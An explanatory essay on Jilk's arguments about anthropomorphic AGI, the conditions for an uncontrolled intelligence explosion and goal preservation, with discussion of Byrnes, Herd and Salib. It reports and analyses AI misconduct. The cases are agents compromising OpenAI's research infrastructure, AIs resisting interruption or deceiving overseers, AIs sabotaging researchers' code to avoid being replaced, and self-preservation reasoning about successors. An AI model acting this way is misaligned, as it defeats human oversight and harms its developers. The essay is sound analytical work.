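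Jilk thinks a changeable mixture of values is safer than a single fixed goal, and observes that people who ruthlessly pursue one aim remind us of sociopaths. But he admits that nobody can know what goals an anthropomorphic AGI would adopt, just as parents can't know what their children will want as adults. This weakens the original case for a human-like design, which was that people could anticipate its behaviour. The remaining hope is that the AGI would want to preserve humanity, as many people want to protect animals. That comparison isn't very reassuring, since people also keep billions of animals in factory farms.

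In his reply to the essay, Byrnes said the next step should be to work out human social instincts in enough detail to write them into code. He opposed most efforts to speed up development of human-like AGI itself, whereas Jilk had urged people to hurry.

Herd has become more pessimistic than Jilk. In his 2025 post *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he still endorses much of the joint paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". He says he only half agreed with them in 2017, as a compromise with his co-authors. In a comment below the post, he adds that its framing is no longer adequate for aligning even a fairly human-like AGI. He argues that the AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer, and that humans themselves aren't well aligned outside their particular social context, which an AGI wouldn't share. He notes that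 atrocities involve ordinary people who go along with their peers or talk themselves into false beliefs about the victims.

Herd now recommends comparing AI with humans mainly as a way to alarm people. Humans pursue goals, deceive one another and are sometimes dangerous. He weakly believes the public would understand AI risk better if it saw the same traits in AI agents. He thinks agents built on language models have more in common with humans than the goal-maximising machines of earlier theory do, but lack the instincts that keep most humans decent. One reader objected that people who fall in love with chatbots may become less cautious.

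Byrnes examines the problem of power in most detail in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 post that doesn't mention Jilk. He concentrates on two built-in rewards. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend feels good, and Approval Reward makes a person feel good when a friend thinks well of them. An extremely powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward should restrain it, because in humans that reward leads to pride in following norms and respecting what others want.

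He then asks whether this restraint depends on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence might know that nobody could find out. But he also notes that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and will openly disagree with people who do mind. He concludes that pride in being honest can persist despite an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motivation develops in the right way.

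An AGI that wants approval from particular people may learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest. Byrnes has more hope for an AGI with a built-in dislike of confusion, which might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He would ask such an AGI to study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

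## Must a self-improving AI have human-like concepts and language?

An AI that set out to design a more intelligent AI would need to know a great deal about computing. It might also have to outwit people who wanted to stop it. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk argues that it could do neither without something like human language and the concepts behind it. He sets two conditions for an uncontrolled intelligence explosion:

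- Each AI in the series must aim to build a more intelligent successor, and be able to do so without human help.
- Each AI must be able to stop people, or earlier AI systems, from interrupting the work.

He compares this to an atomic bomb, which works only if each splitting atom sets off enough others and the chain reaction gets far enough before its own energy blows the material apart.

### Why the series would need concepts

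The conceptual-linguistic faculty links words, which are discrete, to meanings that are graded and overlap. Someone who walks past a bank may think of the word "bank", then of her mortgage, then of the smell of an old marble lobby. The links work in both directions, so the word can also bring a building to mind, and their strength depends on context. People also use concepts to try out actions in their heads, such as logging in to a bank's website to move money. Jilk thinks meanings develop through perception and movement. Older AI programs such as Cyc, a huge collection of hand-written facts, had no such meanings, so their symbols referred only to one another.

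His main example is the speed of light. Suppose an AI has all the equations of physics, with explanations in ordinary language. Many of the equations contain the speed of light, so the AI has to know what light is. Its developers could show it the sun, lightning and fire, but it would have to generalise from these to cases it hasn't seen. It would also need to recognise the instruments that measure light, understand how they work, and tell a physics textbook from a poem about moonlight. If programmers instead entered the figure of 299,792,458 metres per second, they would have to explain what a metre is, which raises the same problem.

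An AI that couldn't use human knowledge would have to rediscover much of it. Jilk estimates that humans, once they had the necessary mental abilities, took about 100,000 years to get close to building AI. A machine would be faster, but it would still have to learn to refine minerals before it could make a transistor, and it wouldn't know in advance that it needed transistors. Jilk can't rule out a lucky shortcut. But an AI that took one would have skipped most of what humans know, and people could exploit its ignorance to stop it.

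To meet the second condition, an AI would have to predict how people might interfere. In the Second World War, the Allies concealed that they had broken the German Enigma code. Jilk thinks an AI that only tracked patterns in human behaviour could fall for a similar trick.

Jilk's argument is weakest where it assumes that people will want to interfere. He reasons that people can withhold any help an AI needs from them, but a company that profits from better AI may keep supplying ideas, chips and electricity. He also dismisses a software-only explosion, partly because the AI couldn't obtain more computing power than people had already given it. People might willingly give it more. That process could produce an AI that nobody can control, even though the process itself wouldn't count as uncontrolled by his definition.

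### Who has cited the argument

Everitt and colleagues cite the paper in a passage about when AGI will arrive. In one sentence, they say Jilk argues that an AGI needs the faculty to use human knowledge or "interact effectively with the world", and that progress toward this faculty could show that AGI is near. This overstates his position, because his claim is about intelligence explosions, not AGI in general, and he expressly declines to claim that an AI must have the faculty to understand and operate in the world.

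The only other known citation is in Jilk's own *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*, which he describes as partly a sequel.

### Do language models have the faculty?

In 2017 Jilk wrote that no AI had the faculty, and that building one that did seemed to require at least one scientific breakthrough. Language models have since learned to use a large share of human knowledge, mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. This poses a problem for his argument. If language models have the faculty, then meanings don't have to come from perception and movement, and the faculty can be much less human than he described. If they lack it, an AI can use human knowledge without it, and his argument about the first condition fails.

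Jilk would do better to accept that current AI systems have a human-like faculty for concepts and language, at least in part. He requires only that an AI's faculty work like the human one in important respects, and says its mechanism may be very different. He also lists questions developers could ask to detect the faculty, and current systems do well on most of them.

| Jilk's question | Do current systems meet it? | Why |
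|---|---|---|
| Can the system learn to link words to meanings? | Yes, if meanings learned from text count | Models use words correctly in new situations, and many also learn from images |
| Does an object or scene activate meanings and words? | Yes, for images | Models can describe photographs they have never seen |
| Does a word activate the right meanings? | Probably | Some internal patterns respond to both a word and a picture of the same thing |
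| Are the links graded, overlapping and sensitive to context? | Yes | A model represents "bank" differently beside "river" and beside "mortgage" |
| Do related words and meanings activate one another? | Yes | Models rely on such associations to predict text |
| Can the system turn language into flexible action in the physical world? | Unclear | Agents do skilled work on computers, which is weaker evidence about physical tools |

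The answer to the third question rests partly on work at the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 its researchers found a pattern of activity inside a language model that responded to both written mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Current systems fit the definition behind the questions less well. Jilk says meanings develop through perception and movement, and a model trained on millions of photographs has never handled an object. In 2021 he suspected that an AI would need a real or virtual body during training to learn some kinds of spatial reasoning. Language models may therefore have only part of the faculty, which would be enough for physics problems on paper but perhaps not for building a light detector.

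None of this depends on whether the models are conscious. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) attributes a similar approach to Turing, who observed that people judge one another's understanding by how they use language and respond to context. Jilk was more cautious about judging by behaviour alone, because developers could engineer a system to pass a test. He wanted them to examine its mechanism as well.

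### How useful is the warning sign?

Jilk's abstract calls the faculty an important indicator of "imminent superintelligence", but his argument supports a weaker claim. If an intelligence explosion requires the faculty, its absence is reassuring, but finding it in an AI doesn't show when an explosion will begin. The AI would also need a drive to build successors, and perhaps the ability to handle physical objects. Language models met most of his criteria well before late 2026, and no uncontrolled explosion has followed.

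Jilk also suggests working backward from his two conditions. He admits that this is nearly circular, but it gives a better warning because developers can measure how close their systems are to meeting each condition.

AI systems are getting closer to the first condition, building a successor without human help. OpenAI published its latest measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to delegate.

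The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that they failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment. They said that the ideas they discussed for one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, came from humans, but that an AI coding tool had helped generate key insights for the next, GPT-6.2 Astra. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

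People and AI together can still speed up progress. The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment. If METR is right, AI can help to build better AI long before it meets Jilk's first condition.

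The second condition, resisting interruption, also remained unmet. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Jilk had hoped for a period in which people could see the danger and still stop the process. In this case they could, though the agents had already done some damage by the time anyone noticed.

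In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to them fell by 59.2% over the following week, but researchers gave more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If the people in charge keep finding ways to continue, an AI has little need to resist interruption.

Jilk's 2021 protocol is a more systematic test than his original questions. Each question is a page-sized image that may include drawings, and the AI answers in text. The AI's developers must not have seen the questions before. Most people should find the questions manageable, and Jilk suggests an average human score of 75% to 90% for open-ended ones. Evaluators start with modest confidence, perhaps 10% to 20%, that the AI matches human abilities. They raise it moderately after a good performance and cut it sharply after a very poor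 one.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt this scoring. AI may have such an unusual mixture of strengths and weaknesses that even the most capable systems sometimes fail obvious tasks. Evaluators who sharply cut their confidence after one bad result could then underestimate a dangerous system. Jilk's partial answer is that people could exploit any gap in the AI's abilities to keep it under control. That works only if the weakness is relevant, since an AI that can't count the chairs in a sketch may still be very good at breaking into computers.

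### Would an AI fear its own successors?

Jilk expects a self-improving AI to develop a concept of itself, because it would find it useful to distinguish the events it controls from those it doesn't. If that didn't give it the concept, it could learn about selves from human writing. It would then see dangers in improving itself. If it built a successor, the successor might destroy it, either because it saw the AI as a threat or by using up the resources the AI needs. If it upgraded itself instead, it might change so much that it no longer counted as the same self. Even adding simulated neurons to a trained network can change its behaviour unpredictably, because nobody knows the right starting strengths for the new connections.

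*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) develops a similar idea in much more detail without citing Jilk. Salib, a law professor, names an unpublished paper by Joshua Gans as the only earlier academic work to examine the question formally. He argues that an AI would have about as much trouble controlling a more capable successor as humans would.

The main reason is that training can produce goals nobody intended. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests. Each chest needed a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys anyway. It had learned to value keys as well as chests. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might find casting more efficient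 and come to value that instead, which the first AI would regard as a failure.

Exact copies would avoid retraining, but they could still become rivals. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy will want to do the same and will compete for the metal. The AI also couldn't count on undoing a bad upgrade. Salib points out that a successor with different goals wouldn't want to change back.

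Salib thinks recognising this danger is easier than improving AI, which in turn is easier than controlling the result. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability while AI systems wait for a solution, at least if they have some influence over the research. They had little in 2026. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to pause. Salib recognises that humans may push ahead without AI systems' cooperation, and suggests the systems might respond by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data. That is more of a concern now that agents write some of the code.

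An AI might build a successor even if it doubted that the successor would share its goal. Suppose an AI wants only to maximise the expected number of paperclips, and would make a million if it built no successor. A successor with the same goal would make a billion, and one with a different goal would make none. The AI should build the successor if there is more than a 0.1% chance that it will share the goal, because 0.1% of a billion is a million. An AI that expected people to replace it soon would accept an even lower chance, because it would make fewer paperclips itself.

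### Would it question its own values?

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Everitt and colleagues mention exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it.

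Jilk replies that a self-improving AI can't be sure of preserving its goals. By Rice's theorem, it has no general method for checking that a new version will keep them, though he accepts that it might find a special-purpose proof, particularly for a minor change. Protecting the part of the program that contains the goal wouldn't be enough, because the goal's effect also depends on the parts that recognise and bring about what the AI values. The AI must therefore stop improving or accept some risk to its goals.

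Jilk then argues that the AI can't use its goals to decide how much risk to accept, because any guidance about risk would already be part of those goals. The AI would have to think beyond its goals and question its values. It might even resist some of its basic drives, as humans do.

This doesn't follow. The paperclip AI faces this choice and makes it by comparing expected numbers of paperclips. It can rank imperfect successors in the same way, preferring one that will spend half its time on paperclips to one that will make only staples. It can accept an imperfect successor without doubting its goal, just as an investor can risk losing money without doubting that she wants money.

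Jilk's argument works better for an AI whose goals depend on learned concepts. Suppose an AI has learned from examples to value human happiness, and is considering a successor that would create billions of simulated people. If its examples included no simulated people, its concept of a human may not settle whether they count as human. The AI can't rank the successor until it decides what its goal means. Its answer may also change as it learns more about minds, even if it never deliberately revises its goal. Salib's account of training makes this more plausible, since it implies that an AI's goals may be spread across billions of numbers that the AI can't interpret.

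An AI in this position would have to reflect on its values, but it wouldn't necessarily move closer to human ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a related hope in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people hope to fool an AI into believing it wants a wonderful future, so that it will modify itself to fit the belief. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that turning completely alien goals into ones compatible with human flourishing may be about as hard as building a human-aligned AI from scratch. They add that an AI that could reliably change its goals in this way would probably realise people were fooling it.
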